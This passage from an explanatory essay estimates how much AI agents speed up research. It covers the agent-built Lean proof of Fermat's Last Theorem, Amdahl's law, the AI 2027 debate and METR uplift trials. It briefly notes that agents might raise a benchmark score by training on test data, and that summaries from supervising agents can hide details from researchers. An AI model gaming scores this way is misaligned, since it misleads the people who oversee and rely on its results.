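| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Tasks per minute rose by 63%, while the peak number of agents rose by 41%, so part of the gain probably came from better planning and less waiting rather than from extra agents. Participants reported less switching and less effort in tracking agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

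Participants in the experiment also didn't have to review or merge the code, which is the most time-consuming part of supervision. In the running example, a tool like this could save much of the 10 minutes of switching and perhaps some of the briefing, but it would do little about the 30 minutes of checking and taking in results. The experiment is good evidence that a decent interface makes three agents easier to manage, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could responsibly sign off on their work at that rate.

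### Dozens of agents and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That appears to be roughly ten times as many agents as most developers direct at once.

According to the theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers once the exponent n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to rewrite a simplified version of his argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they produced 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

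A small team started the run described in Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the mathematics with occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to the timeline, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

Nobody could have checked the work by hand as it came in, because reading the intermediate results at one minute per theorem would have taken about 490 hours, and the whole run lasted about 264. Instead, Lean checked the proofs and rejected any with a gap, and the agent could try again without involving Peng. Each theorem needed almost no human attention, so the formula sets almost no limit on the number of agents.

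Automatic checking doesn't fully explain the run's success, because the first attempts also used Lean and failed. The agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The run succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. It kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, and any agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. In an ordinary project, a researcher keeps much of this information in her head.

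Mathematicians had already published much of the remaining context over the previous thirty years, so in terms of the diary test, that work was the diary. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, writes in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents followed a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects, including Buzzard's.

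Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether it is the statement someone meant to prove. Other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) later used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the published papers. Some intermediate results did not match. For example, some covered only the special curves that this proof needs. Asher found no mathematical error. The differences don't weaken the final theorem, which anyone can read in a few lines, but they would matter to someone who wanted to reuse the intermediate results.

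Anthropic then repeated the exercise, this time without a researcher steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me. The agents coordinated through a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes.

No researcher attended to the thousand agents during the run, but the agents started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. Choosing good milestones is a large part of directing a project. People could do it in advance here because they had learned from the first run what the project needed.

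### What ordinary research can check automatically

Some AI research comes fairly close to these conditions. If the goal is to train a small model to a fixed standard in less time, a script can score every change that agents submit, so one researcher can run hundreds of agents. She still has to check that no agent has improved the score without improving the training, for instance by training on the test data.

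The question in the running example, why a change helps small models but not large ones, has no such score, and a script would accept a correctly fitted curve even if it included the faulty run 14. Once the researcher has found the fault, she can write a program that checks every future run for repeated documents, and this piece of project context will no longer need her attention. But she can't write such a program for a fault nobody has discovered yet.

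Even very good automatic checks would help less here than they did with Fermat. If they cut the time she spends checking and understanding the result from 30 minutes to 10, the task would need 40 minutes of her attention, and the speedup of the delegated work would rise from 8 to 12. If they cut that time to zero, she would still spend 30 minutes on the brief and questions, which limits the speedup to 16.

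The researcher can't remove all of it anyway, because she has to learn from each result before she chooses the next task. In contrast, nobody at Anthropic had to understand the 17,000th theorem, because it was only needed to support the final one.

The Fermat project saved as much effort on briefing as on checking. The goal fit in one line, and the agents worked out which of the 29,500 theorems they needed. A researcher who could hand over a whole question this way would need only one brief for hundreds of tasks, but the agents would have to be able to recognise the answer when they found it. This is often possible in research engineering but usually not when the question is why something happens. Even then, agents can often recognise the answer to part of the question, such as whether they have reproduced a known result or at which training step a gain disappears.

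### Adding people

Adding a second researcher can help when one researcher's attention is the limit, but it also creates training and communication work. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, observed in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers call Brooks's law. Newcomers need to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from one pair in a team of two to 45 in a team of ten.

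In a hypothetical team, each researcher has 40 hours a week to direct agents but spends 2 of those hours with each colleague to keep up with what that colleague knows.

| Researchers | Hours left for directing agents, in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 76 |
| 5 | 160 |
| 10 | 220 |
| 12 | 216 |

Ten people can direct five and a half times as many agents as one person can, and adding a twelfth person reduces the total. Real teams avoid this by splitting a project into parts so that most people need to talk to only a few others. This works to the extent that the parts are separate. In the example, the researcher told one colleague about run 14. If a third person starts directing agents on the same data, they also need to know about that run, and nobody may think to tell them.

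Agents may reduce this overhead. If the researcher writes one sentence about run 14 in the shared notes, a thousand agents can read it as easily as one. Brooks's law applies much less to written context than to what people have to explain to each other. Adding agents would therefore make writing things down more worthwhile, since the same 10 minutes would prevent questions and errors on many more tasks.

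### Adding layers of agents

Another remedy is to put one agent in charge of the others. The lead agent could split the work into tasks, answer their questions and reject poor results, so the researcher would deal with one report instead of four. If the four 8-hour tasks together then took 2 hours of her attention instead of 4, the speedup would double to 16.

There is some evidence that current agents can work this way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle when they must interact as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. A lead agent that hands out bounded tasks fits the first pattern, and Martin's thousand agents had this structure.

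But a supervising agent can pass on only the context it has. If nobody has told it about run 14, it will brief four agents without mentioning the fault and approve four results that depend on it. The researcher would then see a summary of a summary, which may omit the odd point on the curve. In the Fermat runs, extra layers were safe because Lean caught a bad proof no matter how many agents had approved it. Without such a check, layers save the researcher's attention partly by hiding details that would have alerted her. She could counter this by asking for the raw plots and closely checking a random sample of tasks, but that would take up some of the time she had saved.

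### Limits that remain when attention is free

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that only a limited number of agents could work usefully at once, even if they needed no human attention. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced hardly more than one team would have. Extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

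He sees two bottlenecks of this kind in AI research. The first is that experiments have steps that must happen in order. More computing power lets a team run more experiments in parallel, but shortening each one requires something like faster chips. The second is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from each other's results.

Both apply in the running example. The researcher has four tasks that can run in parallel because she has thought of four things worth finding out. A fifth agent would have nothing to do until she had seen the first results and chosen an explanation to pursue. She could give it work from a second project, but then she would have to keep two projects in her head. A developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed made the same point about software, saying that parallel agents become useful "once a project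 has enough space for non-overlapping things".

Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He thinks this could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would.

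In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using that effort in parallel. Prove2Me is a good example of such technology, because dozens of agents used it to finish a project on which similar teams had failed. If tools like it improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, parallelization will not hold research back. If they improve more slowly, progress could still accelerate, but later or less sharply. The argument identifies a limit but does not locate it, and Trammell acknowledges that researchers have barely studied the question.

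He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. The two Fermat runs loosely resemble this experiment because the second used many times more agents and finished about nine times as fast. But the second run also had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 finished lemmas, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the extra agents.

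## Whether the human share of the work caps the speedup

Delegation speeds up only the work that a researcher can hand over. In the example, that is 32 of the 40 hours, and better agents don't shorten the other 8.

### Amdahl's law

If four delegated tasks each need one hour of her attention, she spends 4 hours on them and 8 hours on her own work. That makes 12 hours instead of 40, so the work goes 3.3 times as fast. If the tasks took none of her attention, she would still need 8 hours, and the speedup would be 5.

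To get the general rule, let β be the delegable share and g the factor by which agents speed it up. If the work used to take one unit of time, the delegable part now takes β/g and the rest still takes 1 − β. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

With β = 0.8 and g = 8, the speedup is 3.3. As g grows, β/g shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches the Amdahl ceiling of 1/(1 − β), which is 5 here. The calculation counts only her active time, so it assumes her fan-out is high enough that she never waits for an agent.

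| Attention per 8-hour task | Her total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16 hours | 2.5 |
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 3.3 |
| 30 minutes | 10 hours | 4.0 |
| 15 minutes | 9 hours | 4.4 |
| None | 8 hours | 5.0 |

Each halving of the attention time saves less time than the one before. If she could instead halve her own 8 hours, the speedup would rise from 3.3 to 5, as much as she would gain from eliminating the attention time entirely. Delegating more of the work raises the ceiling much faster than it raises the speedup. If agents could take over 38 of the 40 hours, the ceiling would be 20, but at one hour of attention per eight hours of delegated work, the speedup would be only 5.9.

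The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who doubted that linking many processors together was the best way to build faster machines. In a paper that contains no equations, Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose design might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

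Teams of language models run into the same limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of different sizes, with tasks assigned to agents in advance. Teams gained almost no speed when most steps depended on earlier ones, and even on highly parallel work their speedup was well below the maximum that Amdahl's law allows.

### The premises behind the ceiling

As an argument about AI research, the case for a ceiling needs four premises:

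1. Some of the work on a project needs project context.
2. Only people have that context.
3. People do not get faster at the work that needs it.
4. A project needs that work in a fixed proportion to everything else.

If all four premises hold, the total speedup cannot exceed one divided by the share of the original time spent on such work. People who make this argument often leave the last premise unstated.

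Run 14 shows that some work needs context. But the share the researcher must do herself is smaller than it may seem, because she can often pass the context on. Fitting the curve requires knowing about run 14, but she can explain that in one sentence of the brief. She only has to keep the work if explaining the background would take longer than doing it herself.

The context barrier is the question of whether only people can have project context. AI companies have so far kept the largest decisions with people. Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that METR assessed the risks of agents inside four leading companies and saw no sign that any company let agents decide its research agenda or budget. That could be because agents lack context, but it could also be because they lack judgement or because managers don't trust them yet.

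Agents can be good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts propose experiments on eight research problems, and the same coding agent carried out all the proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. The problems were new to everyone, so nobody had any project context to draw on, and the results were quick to check. If people still choose better on a project that has run for months, context is a plausible reason, though results that are harder to check could also explain it.

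It is probably too strict to assume that people do not get faster. An agent can't decide for the researcher what the results mean, but it can draw the plot she asks for, find the earlier result she half remembers, or argue against her favourite explanation. If this cut her 8 hours to 6, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 6.7. But the ceiling rises only in proportion to how much faster she works, and we shouldn't expect a person to think 100 times as fast.

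### Newman's objection to AI 2027

A 2025 dispute over *AI 2027* concerned much larger speedups. *AI 2027* forecast how AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence within a few years. It estimated that the research still needed after a superhuman coder arrived would take people about 117 years without AI's help or more computing power. It fitted this research into a few years by assuming that AI would multiply the pace by 5 at first, then by 25, 250 and finally 2,000.

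The software engineer Steve Newman replied in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates practically every part of the work, including collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. He gave an example in the comments on the post. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI barely helps with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the overall speedup cannot exceed a factor of 100.

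The forecast had already addressed this objection with the example of an AI that chooses experiments superbly but does nothing to speed up their implementation, which takes half of the researchers' time. Progress could still more than double, because each hour of implementation would go into a better experiment. This example challenges the premise of fixed proportions. Newman answered that AI research has too many different activities for excellence in one to make up for slowness in all the others. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments only well after it had become good at implementing them. About eighteen months later, the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested was good at choosing experiments on problems with quick feedback.

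Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments. The forecast defines its "superhuman AI researcher" as better than the best human researchers at their whole job, so no human share of the work remains to limit the speedup. If this AI ran at 30 times human speed but were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, it would still do them 30 times as fast, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt also considered pure mathematics, where experiments need no computing power. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, he expected progress to become more than 1,000 times as fast. If AI research would not speed up in the same way, he argued, the reason must be a shortage of something like computing power rather than incomplete automation.

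Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. He still had doubts about messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and about whether such speedups are possible with a roughly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts.

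His concession matters little when a person carries the context, because it concerns AI that can do everything a researcher does, and a short-horizon agent by definition cannot. As long as the researcher has to supply 8 of the 40 hours, Newman's original arithmetic applies to her project, and the only ways around it are to speed up her part of the work or to reduce it.

### Whether human effort grows with the project

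The example covers one week of work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how the human effort changes as a task gets larger. He treats a task as a series of E decisions. The agent can guess what the person would want in most of them, but a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) is novel, so the person has to specify what she wants. She also has to check the output, correct errors and cut the task into pieces. Liang assumes that each of these grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so her total effort is

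H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the effort per decision that goes into checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Better agents make the numbers in the bracket smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. In the running example, she spends 0.3 hours for each hour of the original work. An 80-hour project would therefore take her 24 hours, and the speedup would still be 3.3.

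In this model, human effort stays constant as tasks get larger only if all four numbers are zero, in which case the agent can finish a task of any size from a single instruction. If even one number is slightly above zero, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. The Fermat run with a thousand agents came close to the constant case, because nobody steered it after it started.

Liang calls the proportional growth "essentially bookkeeping" because he assumes it for every component. He thinks the missing middle, which depends on five assumptions, is the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

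| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent of one another | One instruction can settle many later decisions, so effort may grow more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The split becomes less sharp, but effort still grows in proportion |
| Someone has to inspect the output | Tests or formal proofs can make checking nearly free |
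| The person knows what she wants | In exploratory work she finds out as she goes, so she has to stay involved |
| The agent does not learn during the task | The novel fraction can shrink as the work goes on |

The assumption of independence looks doubtful for research, since a researcher who writes one line about run 14 in the shared notes doesn't have to repeat it for each later analysis of those runs. Her briefing time may therefore grow more slowly than the number of tasks, even if the agents learn nothing.

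Liang thinks continual learning is the most likely way for his framework to fail. If an agent learned so well that the nth decision had only a 1/n chance of being novel to it, the person would have to specify about 7.5 of the first 1,000 decisions and about 9.8 of the first 10,000. But this removes only one of the four kinds of effort. If she still checked every decision, her total effort would grow in proportion to the size of the project, as before. For her effort to grow more slowly than the project, the agent would have to learn and she would also need good enough reasons to stop checking most of what it does.

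Adding people shortens the calendar time in Liang's model, but coordination overhead limits the gain. With the overhead he assumes, a task of 5,000 decisions takes 100 units of time without AI, using the best team size of 100 people. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 people and takes 55 units. The time falls by less than half because everyone has to fit their work together with that of colleagues who now produce ten times as much. The parameters are invented, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

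### When more of one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner people can finish a fixed amount of work. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get more processors usually solve larger problems. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's law would limit the speedups to roughly 110 to 200. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because it had enlarged the problems, and almost all of the added work could run in parallel.

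Suppose a researcher spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on her own thinking and the other 32 on four tasks that take 8 hours each. If she uses those 32 hours to direct agents instead, they finish 32 tasks. Including her own thinking, the week's work would have taken her 264 hours unaided, so the speedup is 6.6. This exceeds the supposed ceiling of 5, but only if we count the 28 extra tasks as equal in value to the first four.

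How much the extra tasks are really worth depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which says how far more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Kwa gives the example of left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, so σ is zero. Butter and margarine can replace each other easily, so their σ is high. He then uses a standard formula from economics for researcher uplift:

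U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The formula treats research as a combination of two inputs that take up the researcher's time: delegated work and her own thinking. Agents cut the time she needs for a unit of delegated work from 1 hour to 1/g hours, while a unit of her own thinking still takes 1 hour. She therefore does best to use more delegated work relative to her own thinking, and σ determines how far she can shift the mix before the research suffers. The bracket raised to its exponent gives the factor by which her output per hour increases, assuming that she divides her time in the best possible way.

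When σ is 0, the exponents become −1 and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. When σ is between 0 and 1, the term with g still shrinks to nothing as agents improve, which leaves a higher ceiling:

ceiling = (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

This is the Amdahl ceiling raised to a power. At σ = 0.5 the power is 2, so a ceiling of 5 becomes 25. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches U = g^β, which grows without limit as g grows, even though the researcher never gets faster at her own part.

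These are the results for a delegable share of 80%:

| σ | Uplift at g = 8 | Uplift at g = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 39.8 | None |

At one hour of attention per task, which corresponds to g = 8, the choice of σ changes the estimated speedup by less than a factor of two. It matters much more only when delegated work takes almost no attention. Reaching g = 100 would require spending less than five minutes on each 8-hour task, and even then a researcher with σ = 0.5 would be only about halfway to her maximum speedup. For now, she would gain more from reducing the attention each task takes than from learning the true value of σ.

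The value of σ also determines how she should spend her week. At σ = 0, she should keep the original proportions, running about 13 tasks and thinking for nearly 27 hours. At σ = 1, she should run 32 tasks and think for 8 hours, as she did before she had agents. A researcher who spends most of the week thinking because results would otherwise pile up unused is probably working at a low σ.

Economists who study automation generally assume that σ is below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes tasks in such an economy as weak links, because even an infinite amount of some tasks yields only finite output. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives an example close to research. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to decide which hypothesis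 to test.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, puts the elasticity in Jones's model at 0.2 but objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Greenblatt gave Newman the same reply, and in both cases it does not apply while people still do some of the work.

Kwa infers from one company's code output that σ is probably at least 0.5 for AI research. But his σ measures how easily coding and everything else researchers do can substitute for each other. Much of that other work needs no project context, so the figure may be too high for the work that does.

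### What extra experiments can and cannot replace

In research, substitution often means running ten small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Jaffe and Sherburn build this trade-off into their measure. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well reaches the same result in half the computing time, so someone with poorer judgement could catch up by running experiments for twice as long.

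In a small demonstration by Kanke, six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed sets of five small experiments and ranked the experiments in each set. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. Three models judged the results and rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices did better than random picks, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. Each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one processor, so a team could run all five instead of choosing among them.

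Running ten experiments at once works less well when each one takes a month on a large cluster, or when each depends on the last. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. The ten experiments also have to differ, but for one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models proposed the same check first every time, whether alone or in teams.

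Reading the results takes attention too. If the researcher needs 30 minutes to check and understand each one, ten experiments take five hours of her time. That could easily be longer than she would have spent on the thinking the experiments were supposed to replace, unless an agent can reliably discard the uninteresting results.

Extra computation can sometimes replace project context. If nobody remembered the fault in run 14, agents could rerun all the early experiments several times on freshly prepared data, and run 14 would stand out because the new runs disagreed with it. This would use computing power to recover a fact that the researcher could have supplied in one sentence, but with small models it might be worthwhile. If the fault were still in the code that prepares the data, however, every new run would repeat it, so rerunning would not reveal it. Analysing the old results in different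 ways would not help either, because every analysis would include the same bad run.

Running more experiments is also a poor substitute for deciding the project's goal. If the researcher wants to know why a change improves her models, but the agents keep finding settings that make the improvement larger, she may end the week with better models and still not know why the change works.

Using a single σ for all research is therefore a simplification. It is probably high when experiments need few resources, are independent and are easy to score, and low when the project depends on a decision or fact that no experiment can provide.

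### Measuring the human share

Halving the human share doubles the ceiling on the speedup. Before any substitution, the ceiling is 5x at a 20% share, 10x at 10%, and 20x at 5%. Recording how people spend their time, though the obvious way to find the share, measures the wrong thing.

In medicine, for example, researchers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and found that they spent 27% of their day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work (Annals of Internal Medicine, 2016). If all of the face-to-face time had to stay human, the speedup could be at most 3.7. But the researchers recorded what the physicians did and did not assess how much of it was necessary. Some conversations might have been shorter without any loss to the patient, in which case the ceiling would be higher than 3.7.

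The error can also go the other way. If a hospital could abolish half its paperwork without AI, that part of the gain would come from better organisation, and AI would have less work left to speed up. The ceiling also depends on how the human share is defined. One study of surgical wards found that nurses gave direct care for 40% to 56% of a shift but were at the bedside for only 31%. Using these figures as the human share gives ceilings from 1.8 to 3.2.

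The same problem affects the 8 hours in the example. Suppose 3 of them go to a weekly meeting that the project doesn't need. She could drop the meeting today and do the work in 37 hours without agents. The true human share would be 5 hours out of 37, and the ceiling would be 7.4 instead of 5. Now suppose the meeting is necessary, but 4 of the 32 hours counted as delegable depend on things she cannot explain to an agent. The human share would be 12 hours out of 40, and the ceiling would fall to 3.3. A time diary would look the same in both cases.

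Requiring a person's involvement does not necessarily cap the speedup either, because the rule may not fix how much time that person must spend. A radiologist may have to sign every report, but signing takes seconds, and the law sets no minimum time for reading the scan. If an AI company requires a researcher to approve each large training run, each approval could take her a minute or an afternoon, depending on how much she trusts the agents that prepared the run.

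Economists have had a better method since the 1970s, called frontier analysis, which compares organisations that produce the same thing and finds the least input any of them needs. For AI research, one could give many teams the same question and the same agents, then record the fewest human hours in which any team reached a sound answer. This would reveal the best current practice, though not the theoretical minimum. The trial would have to run for months, because teams start without the project context that is supposed to keep the human share high.

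Even a good measurement of the human share would go out of date, because the share depends on how people organise the work and on what agents can do. Amdahl allowed for a design that halved the sequential share of a program. He also remarked that designers had overcome one bottleneck after another, though it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

### How fast research goes and how far it gets

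A ceiling on the speedup limits the rate of progress but not the level research can eventually reach. If researchers can go at most 5 times as fast, they can still reach in 10 years what would otherwise have taken 50. This holds even if discoveries become harder over time, because the same difficulties would also have slowed the researchers without AI.

The 117 years of research in *AI 2027* show how much the rate matters. With a constant speedup of 3.3, the work would take about 35 years. With a speedup of 5 it would take 23 years, and with 25 it would take less than 5. Someone who wants to know whether superintelligence will arrive this decade should care a great deal about the ceiling. It tells them almost nothing about whether superintelligence is possible. (These figures ignore any growth in computing power, as the original estimate did.)

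Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which people always do a small set of tasks themselves. Growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve, but output keeps rising. The equivalent in research would be a speedup that levels off near its ceiling and then increases only as people get better at their part of the work.

They also find that output per person over the next 75 years looks much the same whether or not automation is ever completed, so even a permanent limit might be hard to detect for a long time. The simulation is preliminary, and its estimates of past automation come from ChatGPT's answers to questions, so its dates deserve little weight.

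The human share of the work could limit what research can discover, as well as how fast, if some discoveries required more project context than anyone can hold. People have usually dealt with this by dividing a subject among specialists, but a problem that nobody can divide might stay unsolved however much time automation saved the researcher, because the limit would be human memory.

Even if the human share of the work caps the speedup, people can still work on removing its cause, agents' lack of lasting project knowledge. If giving agents that knowledge would take unaided researchers ten years, a speedup of 3.3 would cut the time to about three years.

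## Measured speedups for individual researchers and developers

The speedup of 3.3 is for a hypothetical researcher. Estimates for real people range from a 19% slowdown to a seventeenfold increase in lines of code. The studies cover different tools and people, and they also measure different outcomes.

### Four quantities that people call a speedup

Suppose again that an agent reduces each 8-hour task to one hour of the researcher's attention, and that she spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on her own thinking. Her speedup depends on what we count.

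| Quantity | In the example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on tasks given to AI | Four tasks take 4 hours of her time instead of 32 | 8 |
| Output per hour | She fills the week with 32 tasks, and gets through work that would have taken her 264 hours | 6.6 |
| Value of the output | Each of the 28 extra tasks is worth a quarter as much as one of the original four | 2.4 |
| Speed on a whole project | A 20-week project has 10 weeks of her work, which now goes 3.3 times as fast, and 10 weeks of waiting for training runs | 1.5 |

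The value figure counts the original week as 40 units, one for each hour, and each extra task as 2 units instead of 8.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* similarly separates uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. Old tasks are those people would have done without AI, and new tasks are those they choose once they have it. The researcher's old week of work goes 3.3 times as fast, but the week she chooses to do with agents goes 6.6 times as fast. METR guesses that people estimating their own speedup in company surveys may be thinking of the new tasks, which would make their answers too high. Measures of output have a similar problem. Kwa points out that eight times as much merged code doesn't mean eight times as much research.

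### Why METR redesigned its randomised trial

METR's early-2025 trial, which found the 19% slowdown, measured how AI affected the time developers took on individual tasks. METR (2026) began a second round in August 2025, when developers had better tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

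METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also reduced participation. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

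If developers leave even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten 2-hour tasks on which AI saves nothing and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, but if the developer withholds the long task, the trial will record no saving.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task had taken, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes briefing an agent, do unrelated work for two hours, and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. If the task takes two hours by hand, the developer could accurately report either a 25% slowdown (two and a half hours from start to finish) or a fourfold speedup (half an hour of attention).

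In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design and listed several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, questionnaires and data from people's ordinary work. It also considered having each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would prevent developers from withholding the tasks best suited to AI, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

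### One research task and two AI models

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud tried out the fixed-task design. Participants all had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset.) They had eight hours of active human time and used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random. Runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active human time to match what runs with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

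This design avoids the worst problems of the earlier trial. Nobody had to work without AI, participants couldn't hold back tasks, and the clock counted only active time. But the factor of 1.8 compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. If someone without AI would need 16 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, the uplift from Fable 5 would be 3.6. If Opus 4.6 didn't help, the uplift from Fable 5 would be 1.8.

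Measuring progress in hours makes sense for a task like this, because the first obvious fix might halve the running time while a much cleverer one later saves only 3%. But the measured speedup depends on how steadily the slower group was improving. If the Opus 4.6 runs had reached their final result after six hours and then stalled, the fairer comparison would be 6 hours to 4.4, a speedup of 1.4.

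The factor also doesn't measure how much the participants contributed. If Fable 5 could have reached the same result alone, the participants' 4.4 hours of work added nothing. Testing this would require comparing these runs with runs in which each model worked alone.

A self-contained task like this is a good test of attention. Participants start with the same script and can time it to see whether a change has worked. They can differ in how well they brief the agent, when they step in and how long they spend reading its output. A better model may need shorter briefs and fewer corrections, which would directly reduce the active hours.

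The task is a much weaker test of project context, because nobody has any at the start. After six hours a participant will know which changes failed, but the agent can have the same information if it has kept notes. The task includes nothing like the fault in run 14. On a long project, switching to Fable 5 might therefore save less time, since even a better model lacks information that nobody has given it. It might also save more, if Fable 5 is better at finding such faults in old data.

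Specialists have already spent years speeding up the code that AI companies use to train their best models. METR (2026) warned in July that agents might do well on "textbook" or "toy" optimisation problems without being able to contribute to highly optimised frontier algorithms.

A natural experiment found a much smaller difference between models. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a US export control directive that made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. The study compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5, most of whom fell back on Opus 4.8, with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within a week. This share was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The Fable 5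 users also didn't slow down without it, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

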